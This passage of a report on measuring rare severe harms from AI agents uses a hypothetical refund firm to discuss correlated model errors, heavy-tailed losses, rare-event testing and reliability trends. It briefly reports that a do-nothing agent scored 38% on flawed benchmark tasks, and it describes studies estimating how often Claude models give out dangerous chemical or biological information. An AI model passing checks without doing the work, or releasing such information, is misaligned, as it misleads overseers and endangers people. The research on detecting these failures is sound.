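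Shared infrastructure can have the same effect even when the model hasn't changed. On March 31, 2026, about a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan, China, and some passengers were stuck for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A later article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), traced the outage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud, which triggered a rule that made each car stop where it was. That rule is sensible for one car, but when so many cars followed it at once on the city's main ring roads, they caused severe congestion and several rear-end collisions.

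### Whether different models make different mistakes

The firm could split its cases evenly between agents built on two companies' models. A faulty update from one company would then affect only half the cases, but the split would help less with hard cases, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another set of 14,042. When two of the 349 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 71 models, it was 60% compared with 33%.

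More accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size. Part of this may come from mistakes in the answer key, which make every good model look wrong in the same way. If the pattern is real, today's models probably share more errors than the older ones in the study.

Other tests also suggest that different models tend to make the same mistakes. On the benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human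 forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction, but this affects human forecasters too.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to buy models from different companies. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies had more correlated errors than two weak models from the same company, and sharing a company did not predict correlation. Kim and colleagues found mixed results. Among their 71 models, sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model raised it by about 5. Among the 349 models, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 points, and the same increase in accuracy raised it by about 1.

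Variety helped in an experiment on code. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had coding agents write 48 programs to one specification and ran them on a million random inputs. A single program failed 387 times on average. Groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times on average, about two-thirds fewer. If the programs had failed independently, a group of three would have averaged less than one failure. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which suggests that the refund firm might gain as much from rewriting an unclear policy as from adding a second agent.

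One very good agent can still be a better choice than several. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt the common objection that a single shared algorithm leaves more people shut out everywhere. They accept that several algorithms bring more information to a set of decisions than one does, provided the one is only about as good as each of the others. That condition often fails. Suppose the refund firm's second-best agent causes severe harms twice as often as the best one. Giving it half the cases would raise the average cost of severe harms from $0.50 to $0.75 a case, adding $250,000 a month, and the firm's only benefit would be that its bad months were less severe.

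### Building up a year's losses

So far every severe harm has cost exactly $50,000. Banks have a standard way to drop that assumption when they estimate losses from events such as fraud and system failures. As *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables* (2026) describes it, the bank draws the number of events in a year from a Poisson distribution and the size of each from a heavy-tailed one, such as the lognormal, Weibull or Pareto. The year's loss is the sum:

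S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

Here N is the number of events and each X is the size of one. The distribution of S rarely has a neat formula, so a computer simulates a very large number of years and estimates the distribution from the results. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends the same approach for harms from AI agents, because such harms are rare and severe.

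The refund agent causes 120 severe harms in an average year. Suppose each costs at least $10,000, and the chance that one costs more than x dollars is (10,000/x)^1.25. This Pareto distribution has the same $50,000 average as before. Half of the harms now cost less than $17,400, one in about 316 costs more than $1 million, and one in about 5,600 costs more than $10 million.

Harms above $1 million make up almost a third of the long-run cost, although the firm would see one only every two or three years. Harms above $10 million make up 18% and would come about once in 47 years, so a firm with a few years of records has probably never had one. Its average past loss then underestimates the long-run cost, and the firm can't tell this from its records.

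In this example, about four years in five cost less than the true average of $6 million, and the median year costs about $4.5 million. Averaging ten years of losses helps little, because the result is still typically about a sixth too low. Occasionally the ten years include a giant loss, and then the average is too high by much more than that.

| How severe harms happen | Average year | Median year | 1-in-200 year |
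|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, $50,000 each | $6 million | $6 million | $7.5 million |
| 100 at a time, $50,000 each | $6 million | $5 million | $20 million |
| Independently, Pareto sizes | $6 million | $4.5 million | about $38 million |

A 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any given year, and European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive one. An agent can be worth running on average over many years and still cause a loss that bankrupts the firm in one of them. In the example, the agent saves $47.4 million a year before severe harms, which would cover even a $38 million loss. But a firm that had already passed the savings on to customers through lower prices might not have the money.

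The average is itself uncertain. If the exponent were 1.1 instead of 1.25, the average harm would cost $110,000 rather than $50,000, and at 1 or below the formula has no finite average. From a year's 120 harms, the firm could estimate the exponent only with a standard error of about 0.11, so it couldn't confidently rule out an average more than twice its estimate.

Faulty updates and heavy tails can also combine, since nobody knows in advance how many cases a bad update will spoil. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) handles a similar problem in insurance by adding one extra heavy-tailed loss, A, to the ordinary claims:

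P(A ≥ t) = 1 / (1 + γt/(ns))^(1/γ)

Here n is the number of policyholders, s sets the scale and γ sets how heavy the tail is. An insurer can use this without mapping every link between its customers, which may be impossible for cyber risks. The refund firm could treat its monthly cases as n and a fleet-wide fault as A, though it would have to guess γ.

When the same faults occur across many firms, they can add up to a loss for a whole industry. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) reports on a study by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen. The study distinguishes concentration, where many firms depend on one provider, from correlation, where separate systems fail alike because they share data, design or ways of making decisions. Its example of shared dependence is the faulty security update of 2024, which disabled about 8.5 million devices but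 did not directly involve AI. The study's evidence on AI comes from 50 expert interviews, not recorded losses.

Insurers share large storm losses with reinsurers, who can watch for a named storm and measure its strength. A fault in a widely used model has no such outside trigger or obvious scale of severity, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) rates the risk of correlated losses across customers as low or manageable for now because most deployments are narrow, but expects that to change quickly as firms come to depend on a few model providers.

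### When the figures stop holding

These calculations all assume that the harm rate is stable. An update can change it overnight, as Anthropic's users found, and so can a new mix of cases. Waymo's robotaxis keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A harm rate from the old cities may therefore not hold in the new ones. The refund firm would face the same problem if it started selling in another country.

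Monthly totals vary more when the rate of severe harm is unstable, even if the average is right. If the agent averages 5 severe harms in half of its months and 15 in the other half, the overall average is still 10, but the firm would have more than 17 in about 13% of months, compared with 1.4% at a steady rate.

The calculation also requires the number of tasks performed. The refund firm can count its own cases, but outsiders usually can't. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026) reports that AI incidents rose about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That growth alone doesn't show whether AI became more dangerous, because if use grew faster than incidents, the rate per task fell. Past claims are little help so far. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits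 in which firms that only deploy AI barely appear.

Finally, someone has to put a price on each harm, and counting only the direct damage can leave out most of the cost, because the service may be suspended or restricted afterward. The Wuhan outage delayed the passengers of a hundred cars by two hours, but a hundred days later Baidu's service there was still suspended and most of the cars were parked under covers. In November 2026 California banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove into work zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market, as Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. If a regulator reacted to ten leaked bank accounts by stopping the refund agent, the firm would lose $3.45 million for each month the agent stayed off, on top of the $500,000 it had budgeted for the leaks.

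## Measuring failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

The refund firm's budget depends on a severe-harm rate of 1 in 100,000 cases, which the firm can't easily check. Suppose it tries the agent on 10,000 cases and finds no severe harm. At the planned rate, this would happen about 90% of the time, so the result is consistent with that rate, but it is also consistent with much higher ones.

### What a clean trial shows

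If severe harm occurs at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is about e^(−rn). By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce no severe harm in n cases less than 5% of the time. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so by the rule of three, n cases without severe harm show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

If 10,000 cases produce no severe harms, the upper limit on their rate is 1 in 3,333. At that rate, severe harms would cost $15 a case, and the agent would cost more than three times as much as the staff.

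Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of severe harm is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases with no severe harm. If one occurs, the test needs about 474,000 cases in total, with no second harm. The larger number comes from solving e^(−rn)(1 + rn) = 0.05, where the left side is the probability of at most one harm in n cases at rate r. This gives rn = 4.74.

| Severe harms seen | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 12,700 |
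|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 38,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 98,000 |

The agent in the example would almost certainly fail a test that requires 300,000 clean cases, because at its true rate of 1 in 100,000 it would cause three severe harms on average. An agent with half that rate would still pass only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, an agent would need a true rate of about 1 in 1.3 million. In practice, a test of reasonable length can only show that an agent's rate is below a limit several times higher than the true one.

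The firm can justify deployment with much less. The agent costs $0.70 a case before severe harms, while the staff cost $4.65 a case in total. At $50,000 each, severe harms would cancel that difference if they happened about once in 12,700 cases. A test of 98,000 cases with no more than three severe harms would show that the agent is cheaper than the staff, and an agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass it about 98% of the time. But counting harms doesn't show how large they can get. If the average severe harm cost $110,000, the break-even rate would be about 1 in 27,800, and the firm would need a longer test.

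Running 98,000 cases would cost the firm $39,200. If checking a case by hand costs as much as handling it by hand, checking adds $392,000, and the whole test costs about an eighth of one month's savings. Running costs vary widely between models. For the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports costs of about $11 for DeepSeek V3 and $180 for Claude Opus 4.1. At those prices, 300,000 such tasks would cost between $64,000 and $1.1 million.

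### Software too reliable to certify by testing

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of this kind of testing decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

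The two NASA engineers also examined the usual shortcuts. Testers can fix each bug as it appears and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that curve, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Testers can also run several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. This helps only if the versions rarely fail together, and showing that takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

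Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) explains why fixing bugs gives diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In their data from a command-and-control system, nearly twelve times as much testing improved reliability by a factor of less than four.

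They also showed that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for a period t₀ without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of lasting a further t. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000. On this formula, 300,000 clean refund cases would give the firm only a 23% chance of a clean month afterwards. An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence can expect better odds, but a developer's track record adds little. If ten out of ten earlier products met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11/12 chance of doing so, assuming it is like the old ones.

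Kalra and Paddock did the calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

Measuring a failure rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, researchers need to see about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. Showing with reasonable certainty that self-driving cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, and showing they were 5% safer would take 215 billion. The refund firm would need about 9.6 million cases, nearly ten months of work, to learn its severe-harm rate to within 20%,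 and by then the harms would have cost it $4.8 million.

None of these researchers recommended simply testing for longer. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing choices: accept less demanding targets, or stop trying to prove reliability by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini recommended simple designs, small changes between versions, and separate safety mechanisms that engineers can analyse in isolation. They also advised designing the surrounding system so that it does not depend on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidance at the time told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, tests of chosen scenarios, pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

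The refund agent is easier to test than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli noted that if a system receives only one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testers can reach the aviation target in 16 days. The firm's target is set per case and is much looser than aviation's, and thousands of copies of the agent can run test cases at once. But the firm is likely to run short of realistic cases and reliable ways to check the results.

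### Testing where failures are likely

A firm that knows roughly where its agent fails can test those cases more heavily and then adjust its estimate of the failure rate to account for the extra tests, a method called importance sampling.

Suppose 1% of refund cases involve a payment split with a gift card, and these cases cause 90% of the severe harms. A random test of 20,000 cases would contain about 200 gift-card cases and an average of 0.2 severe harms. If the firm makes half of the test gift-card cases, it should see about nine. Because the test has fifty times the normal share of these cases, each harm among them counts as a fiftieth of a harm. The estimate is 9/50 divided by 20,000, or 9 in a million, close to the true rate of 10 in a million. In general, the estimate is

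(1/n) × Σ P(x)/Q(x)

where the sum runs over the failed cases, P(x) is how often a case like x comes up in real use, and Q(x) is how often it comes up in the test.

The missing 1 in a million comes from harms in the other 99% of cases, which the test was very unlikely to catch. Even if all 10,000 test cases from that group were harmless, the firm could conclude only that the group's harm rate is below 1 in 3,333, by the rule of three. The test therefore gives the firm a much better estimate of the harms it already knows where to look for, without improving its guarantee about the rest.

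The firm may not know which inputs cause failures. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used a program to find such inputs automatically. They turned school arithmetic problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three fairly small models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and found that failures were concentrated in certain inputs. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

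The program first draws problems at random and notes which names and numbers appear in the ones the model gets wrong. It makes those names and numbers more likely in the next draw and repeats the process for ten rounds. Finally, it mixes some random sampling back in, so no kind of problem disappears from the test, and estimates the failure rate with the weights above.

On one template, the researchers used up to a million evaluations to measure failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen, with standard errors of roughly 1–3% of the estimates. For one model on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer evaluations than random testing would have. Elsewhere the savings were at most about 17-fold and often between two- and fivefold.

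Despite the paper's title, most of the failure rates it measures are between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, or three to four nines of reliability. When a million evaluations produced no failures, the researchers could conclude only, with 99% confidence, that the rate was below 0.00053%, or about 1 in 189,000.

The method depends on failures being concentrated. When a model failed on 2.6% of the problems in a template, its mistakes were more spread out and the saving almost vanished. The researchers counted a failure only when the majority of several answers to a problem was wrong, which filters out random slips. When they took the majority of 4 answers instead of 16, the 156-fold saving almost disappeared. A refund agent normally handles each case once, so its random slips matter. To save money, the researchers stored 16 to 40 answers to each problem and drew from them repeatedly, so a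 million evaluations did not use a million fresh sets of answers.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Another approach gets more information from each test case. An agent might handle a case safely in one test but cause harm in one of every thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the elicitation probability. They estimate it for every test query and use the highest estimates to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

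Suppose the worst of a hundred refund cases has a 10^−6 chance of ending in harm, and the worst of a thousand has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of cases. The worst of 10,000 would have a chance of 10^−2.67, and the worst of 100,000 a chance of 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60. This pattern comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The researchers transform each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are.

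The whole curve also gives an estimate of the chance of at least one bad outcome in n queries. If p is each query's chance of a bad outcome, this is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all n queries. It is closest to what the refund firm wants to know, and it can be high even if no single query is very dangerous.

Most of the experiments tested whether Claude models would give out dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Forecasts of the chance of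 at least one bad outcome were off by a factor of about 20 on average, even with 1,000 test queries.

If the firm's severe-harm rate were 20 times higher than forecast, severe harms would cost $10 a case instead of $0.50, and the agent would lose money. The forecast is more useful as a warning, since it can reveal a risk before anyone has seen a harm.

The researchers tested the method on query sets up to a thousand times larger than the one they started from, and assumed the test queries came from the same source as the real ones. A fraudster who adapts to the agent breaks that assumption. The forecast also comes from a line fitted to only ten points, so it depends on which queries happened to be in the test.

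Measuring the probabilities is harder for agents. In most of these experiments, the researchers could read the probability of a particular text directly from the model. Whether an agent causes harm depends on a chain of actions, so the firm would have to run each case many times. Running a thousand cases 100 times each would cost $40,000, but a case with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm would usually show no harm in its 100 runs. Like importance sampling, the method works best when a few cases fail often.

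### When the test itself is wrong

All these calculations assume that testers can tell a failure from a success, but benchmarks often mislabel them. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Models were significantly more accurate on the clean tasks. They also appeared less overconfident, because the benchmark's wrong answers had caused confident, correct responses to be marked as failures.

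Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, contain errors. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a model therefore can't honestly score much above 93% on it. Carefully constructed tests can contain errors too. Reviewers who checked the 580 test tasks of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) by hand found that 101 needed correcting.

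Errors in the answer key make rare failures hard to find. If 1% of the firm's 300,000 test cases had a wrong expected answer, the results would include up to 3,000 false failures and about three real severe harms.

Some errors come from the scoring program. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer cancelled two flights and asked what the other upcoming ones cost. The agent made every expected change to the database and correctly answered $708. The scoring program marked the task as failed because it was checking for "1628".

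Scoring errors can also make agents look better than they are. Some τ-bench tasks require no change to the database, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a useful check for the opposite error. Two AI models read the record of each failed run along with the policy and the answer key. They attribute the failure to the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy and reasonably met the customer's request, and a fault in the task best explains the failure. Because this check covers only failed runs, it won't catch undeserved passes.

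The refund firm can't afford to read every case closely forever, so it will probably use a model as a judge. Suppose the judge misses a fifth of severe harms and wrongly flags one safe case in a thousand. In 300,000 cases it would raise about 300 false alarms, which staff could check in a few days. The missed harms are more dangerous because nobody reviews them. A clean result over n cases shows only that the rate of harms the judge can detect is below 3/n, so the limit on the true rate is 3/(0.8n). To establish the same limit, the firm needs 375,000 clean cases instead of 300,000.

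Test cases can also differ from real ones. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that a figure measured in one environment doesn't carry over to another. If the firm's tests left out cross-border returns, which make up 1 case in 1,000, and the agent caused severe harm in 1% of them, those returns alone would cause severe harm in 1 of every 100,000 cases, the entire rate the firm had planned for. Smaller differences matter too. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models coped well with simulated tool failures but did worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning.

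Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve this. If the firm ran each of 50 tasks 6,000 times, it would learn a lot about those 50 tasks but very little about the other kinds of cases customers will bring.

### A testing procedure for the refund firm

1. **Define the harm first.** The firm should list what counts as a severe harm, such as paying the wrong person or revealing bank details, before seeing any results. It should count cases rather than steps. If the test system blocks real payments, an attempt to send money to a stranger counts as a harm.

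2. **Use real cases.** The firm should draw different cases at random from a recent month, including the awkward ones, and run a fixed version of the agent on copies of its systems. Old records can't answer an agent's new questions, so staff or a simulated customer will have to, and the firm should follow up with a small live pilot.

3. **Fix the length in advance.** To show that the agent is cheaper than the staff, the firm could run 98,000 cases and accept up to three severe harms. If it keeps testing until the result looks good, even a bad agent may eventually pass.

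4. **Test the judge.** The firm should mix known harms into the records, without telling the reviewers which they are, and measure what share they catch. Staff should check every case that the judge flags and a random sample of those that it passes.

5. **Search for trouble separately.** With part of the budget, the firm should test unusual payments, angry customers and attempted fraud much more heavily than they occur in real life. It should fix what it finds, but keep these cases out of the main count unless it weights them properly.

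6. **Report a limit along with the count.** Suppose the 98,000 cases contain two detected severe harms and the reviewers caught 90% of the planted ones. The limit is 6.3/(0.9 × 98,000), so the firm can report a rate below about 1 in 14,000 with roughly 95% confidence, provided that real harms are as easy to spot as the planted ones. It should also name the version of the agent, the month the cases came from and any kinds of case it left out.

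7. **Test again after changes.** A new model, instruction or tool can introduce a fault that the old version didn't have, so the earlier clean cases no longer count in full. The firm can rerun the cases that went wrong before as a quick check, but it needs fresh random cases to support a new limit.

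## Forecasting whether the last errors fall as fast as the first

The refund firm can test how often today's agent fails. If the agent fails too often, the firm also has to forecast when a later version will be reliable enough. Developers have raised agents' success rates very quickly, but most benchmarks only measure reliability up to about 90% or 99%. The firm worries most about severe harms that happen once in 100,000 cases. Researchers have little direct evidence on how fast such rare errors decline, so they have to infer it from the decline in more common ones.

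### Three meanings of "as fast"

Suppose that in one year the agent's ordinary errors fall from 1% of cases to 0.1%, and its severe harms fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. Ordinary errors fell by 0.9 percentage points and severe harms by only 0.0009. But both fell by 90%, and each took one year to gain a nine.

Progress on the last errors always looks slow in percentage points, because so few errors are left to remove. The proportional reduction matters more to the firm, since a tenfold cut in severe harms lowers their cost from $0.50 a case to $0.05. If an agent's error rate falls by the same proportion every year, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same time.

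Reliability can improve at a steady pace even when each additional nine takes more work. If each nine takes ten times as much work as the last, but the developer's capacity for that work grows tenfold every two years, the agent gains a nine every two years. Progress would then slow sharply if investment stopped growing. Karpathy's remark that every nine takes the same amount of work is about effort, whereas most published trends are about calendar time.

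### How many fixes each nine takes

Suppose developers remove one kind of failure at a time, starting with the most common, and each fix eliminates its kind completely. The number of fixes needed for each additional nine of reliability then depends on how quickly frequency falls from one kind to the next.

In a halving model, each kind of failure is half as common as the one before it, so the most common kind makes up 1/2 of all failures, the next 1/4, and so on. Fixing the k most common kinds leaves (1/2)^k of the failures. Each nine of reliability is a tenfold cut in failures, so it takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more fixes. If each kind were 90% as common as the one before, every nine would take about 22 fixes.

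In an inverse-square model, frequency falls as one over rank squared, so the second kind is a quarter as common as the first and the tenth is a hundredth as common. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.64, so the most common kind makes up 1/1.64, or 61%, of all failures. The share left after k fixes is

0.61 × (1/(k + 1)² + 1/(k + 2)² + …) ≈ 0.61/k

Each further nine therefore takes ten times as many fixes as the one before.

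| Share of original failures removed | Total fixes, halving model | Total fixes, inverse-square model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 6 |
| 99% | 7 | 61 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 608 |
| 99.99% | 14 | 6,079 |

Early progress doesn't show which model applies. The four most common kinds of failure make up 94% of all failures in the halving model and 87% in the inverse-square model, so an agent improves quickly at first in both.

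Failures also get harder to find in both models. If developers learn about a kind of failure only when it happens, each new kind takes twice as many cases to reveal as the last in the halving model, so each additional nine takes ten times as many cases as the one before. In the inverse-square model, each additional nine takes a hundred times as many. An agent's use would have to grow that fast for developers to keep adding nines at the same pace, unless they find failures in some other way, such as targeted testing.

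*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) argues that real failures are concentrated in a few recurring kinds. One catalogue it cites sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. In a study of code written by 14 models, two types of error made up 86% of the failures. The paper assumes that the number of kinds discovered grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. On its cautious estimate of the rate, finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. Each kind would then be about 58% as common as the one before, which is close to the halving model and implies about 4.3 fixes per nine.

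Their evidence for the logarithm is thin. They call it a postulate, and they estimated the rate from the final number of categories in published catalogues, without tracking how that number grew. The categories are broad. One of the two common code errors, AssertionError, usually means only that the program gave the wrong output, which could have hundreds of causes. They mention an alternative, Heaps' law, in which the number of kinds of failure grows roughly as the square root of the number of failures, as it does in the inverse-square model.

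The refund firm could check this on its own agent. Staff would sort a sample of ordinary errors by cause and count the causes as the sample grew. As the sample grew from 1,000 errors to 10,000, the number of causes would rise from about 10 to 14 in the halving model and from about 43 to 138 in the inverse-square model. The agent makes 10,000 ordinary errors a month, so the firm could collect the data quickly, but the result would depend on how finely staff divided the causes. The same check on severe harms would take years because there are only ten a month.

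Arbuzov and colleagues also distinguish between all possible uses of a language model, where new kinds of failure can keep appearing without limit, and one fixed deployment, where the number of kinds may be finite. If the refund firm kept the same policies, tools and customers, its developers might eventually fix every kind of failure. That the number is finite is an assumption too, and a new refund policy or expansion into a new country could add more kinds.

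Developers don't fix failures one kind at a time, since a new AI model can reduce hundreds of kinds at once and introduce a few others. Trends in agents' overall success rates are therefore a better guide to the speed of progress than either model of how errors fall.

### METR's evidence for equal speed

If reliability lagged behind ability, agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, would grow more slowly than their 50% horizon. METR describes its 50% and 80% trends as "very similar" and expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. It does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks. Those tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take.

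If the 50% and 80% horizons double in the same time, and this holds at higher success rates, each additional nine of reliability takes the same time to reach. On METR's curve, an agent's failure rate on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon h is roughly (t/h)^β, where t is the task length and β is the curve's slope. Each doubling of h divides the failure rate by 2^β, so a nine, which is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, takes 3.3/β doublings. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss estimated that horizons double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure. At that rate, a nine takes about 14 months if the slope is 1 and about 24 months if it is 0.6.

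The speed depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the time horizon's doubling time at about 3 months for competition mathematics and 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. With a slope of 1, another nine of reliability would take 10 months in mathematics and five and a half years in driving.

Two statistical comparisons give some support to the view that the last errors fall as fast as the first. When Alex Barry tested alternative curves for METR, the version that gave every AI the same slope best predicted results on held-out tasks. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on newer data, where the shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, a better AI's odds of success are higher by the same factor on every task. An improvement that raises success from 50% to 91% on one task also raises it from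 90% to 98.9% on a second and from 99% to 99.9% on a third. Once failures are rare, the failure rate therefore falls by about the same proportion on every task.

As Barry suggested, the shared slope may have done better only because METR has too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each AI accurately. A small lag in reliability could go unnoticed in data this noisy.

### Doubts about the 80% trend

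METR calculates its 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so performance on hard tasks affects the estimate for easy ones. One of the measure's creators explained in a METR note that an AI's 80% horizon could shrink because the AI got better at tasks it usually fails.

In recent figures, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year later, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, about ten times its 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Taken at face value, this means that reliability lagged behind growth in the 50% horizon.

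Barry's alternative curves weaken that conclusion. For recent models, reasonable choices of curve raised the 80% horizon by up to 100% and lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. At those extremes, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 would fall from ten to about three. Errors in the estimated human times also push the 80% horizon down. Barry thought correcting them might raise it by about 20%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

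Much of the widening comes from a few failures on very short tasks, which flatten the whole curve. These failures are a nuisance for a statistician estimating how long a task an agent can handle, but occasional failures on easy tasks are the main problem for a firm whose cases take a clerk ten minutes. It would help to know how many of these failures came from broken tasks rather than from the agents.

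Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long for a task picked at random. By Moss's estimate, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. METR's staff dispute the size of the correction, but even if Moss is right, it would lower the whole trend while barely changing its slope, so each milestone would arrive later by a roughly fixed delay. With the correction, Moss's forecast date for an 80% horizon of one month became later by 20 months assuming exponential growth and by 11 months assuming accelerating growth. Both assumptions fit the past data about equally well.

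The task suite also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added its latest estimate, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, so the trend doesn't cover the stronger models that followed. Parts of the earlier trend rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the leading AIs' horizons in 2025 lay between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Adding longer tasks would let METR measure longer horizons, but it would do little for a refund firm, which needs evidence about success rates above 99% on short tasks.

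### The Princeton study's evidence for a lag

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton directly measured the reliability of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general research and computer work, and each of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with verified answers. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of data that the agents received.

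| Dimension | Main measures | Change over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task have the same result, take similar steps and cost similar amounts | Little improvement |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is more confident when it is right | Match with success rate clearly better; ability to tell right answers from wrong ones better on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
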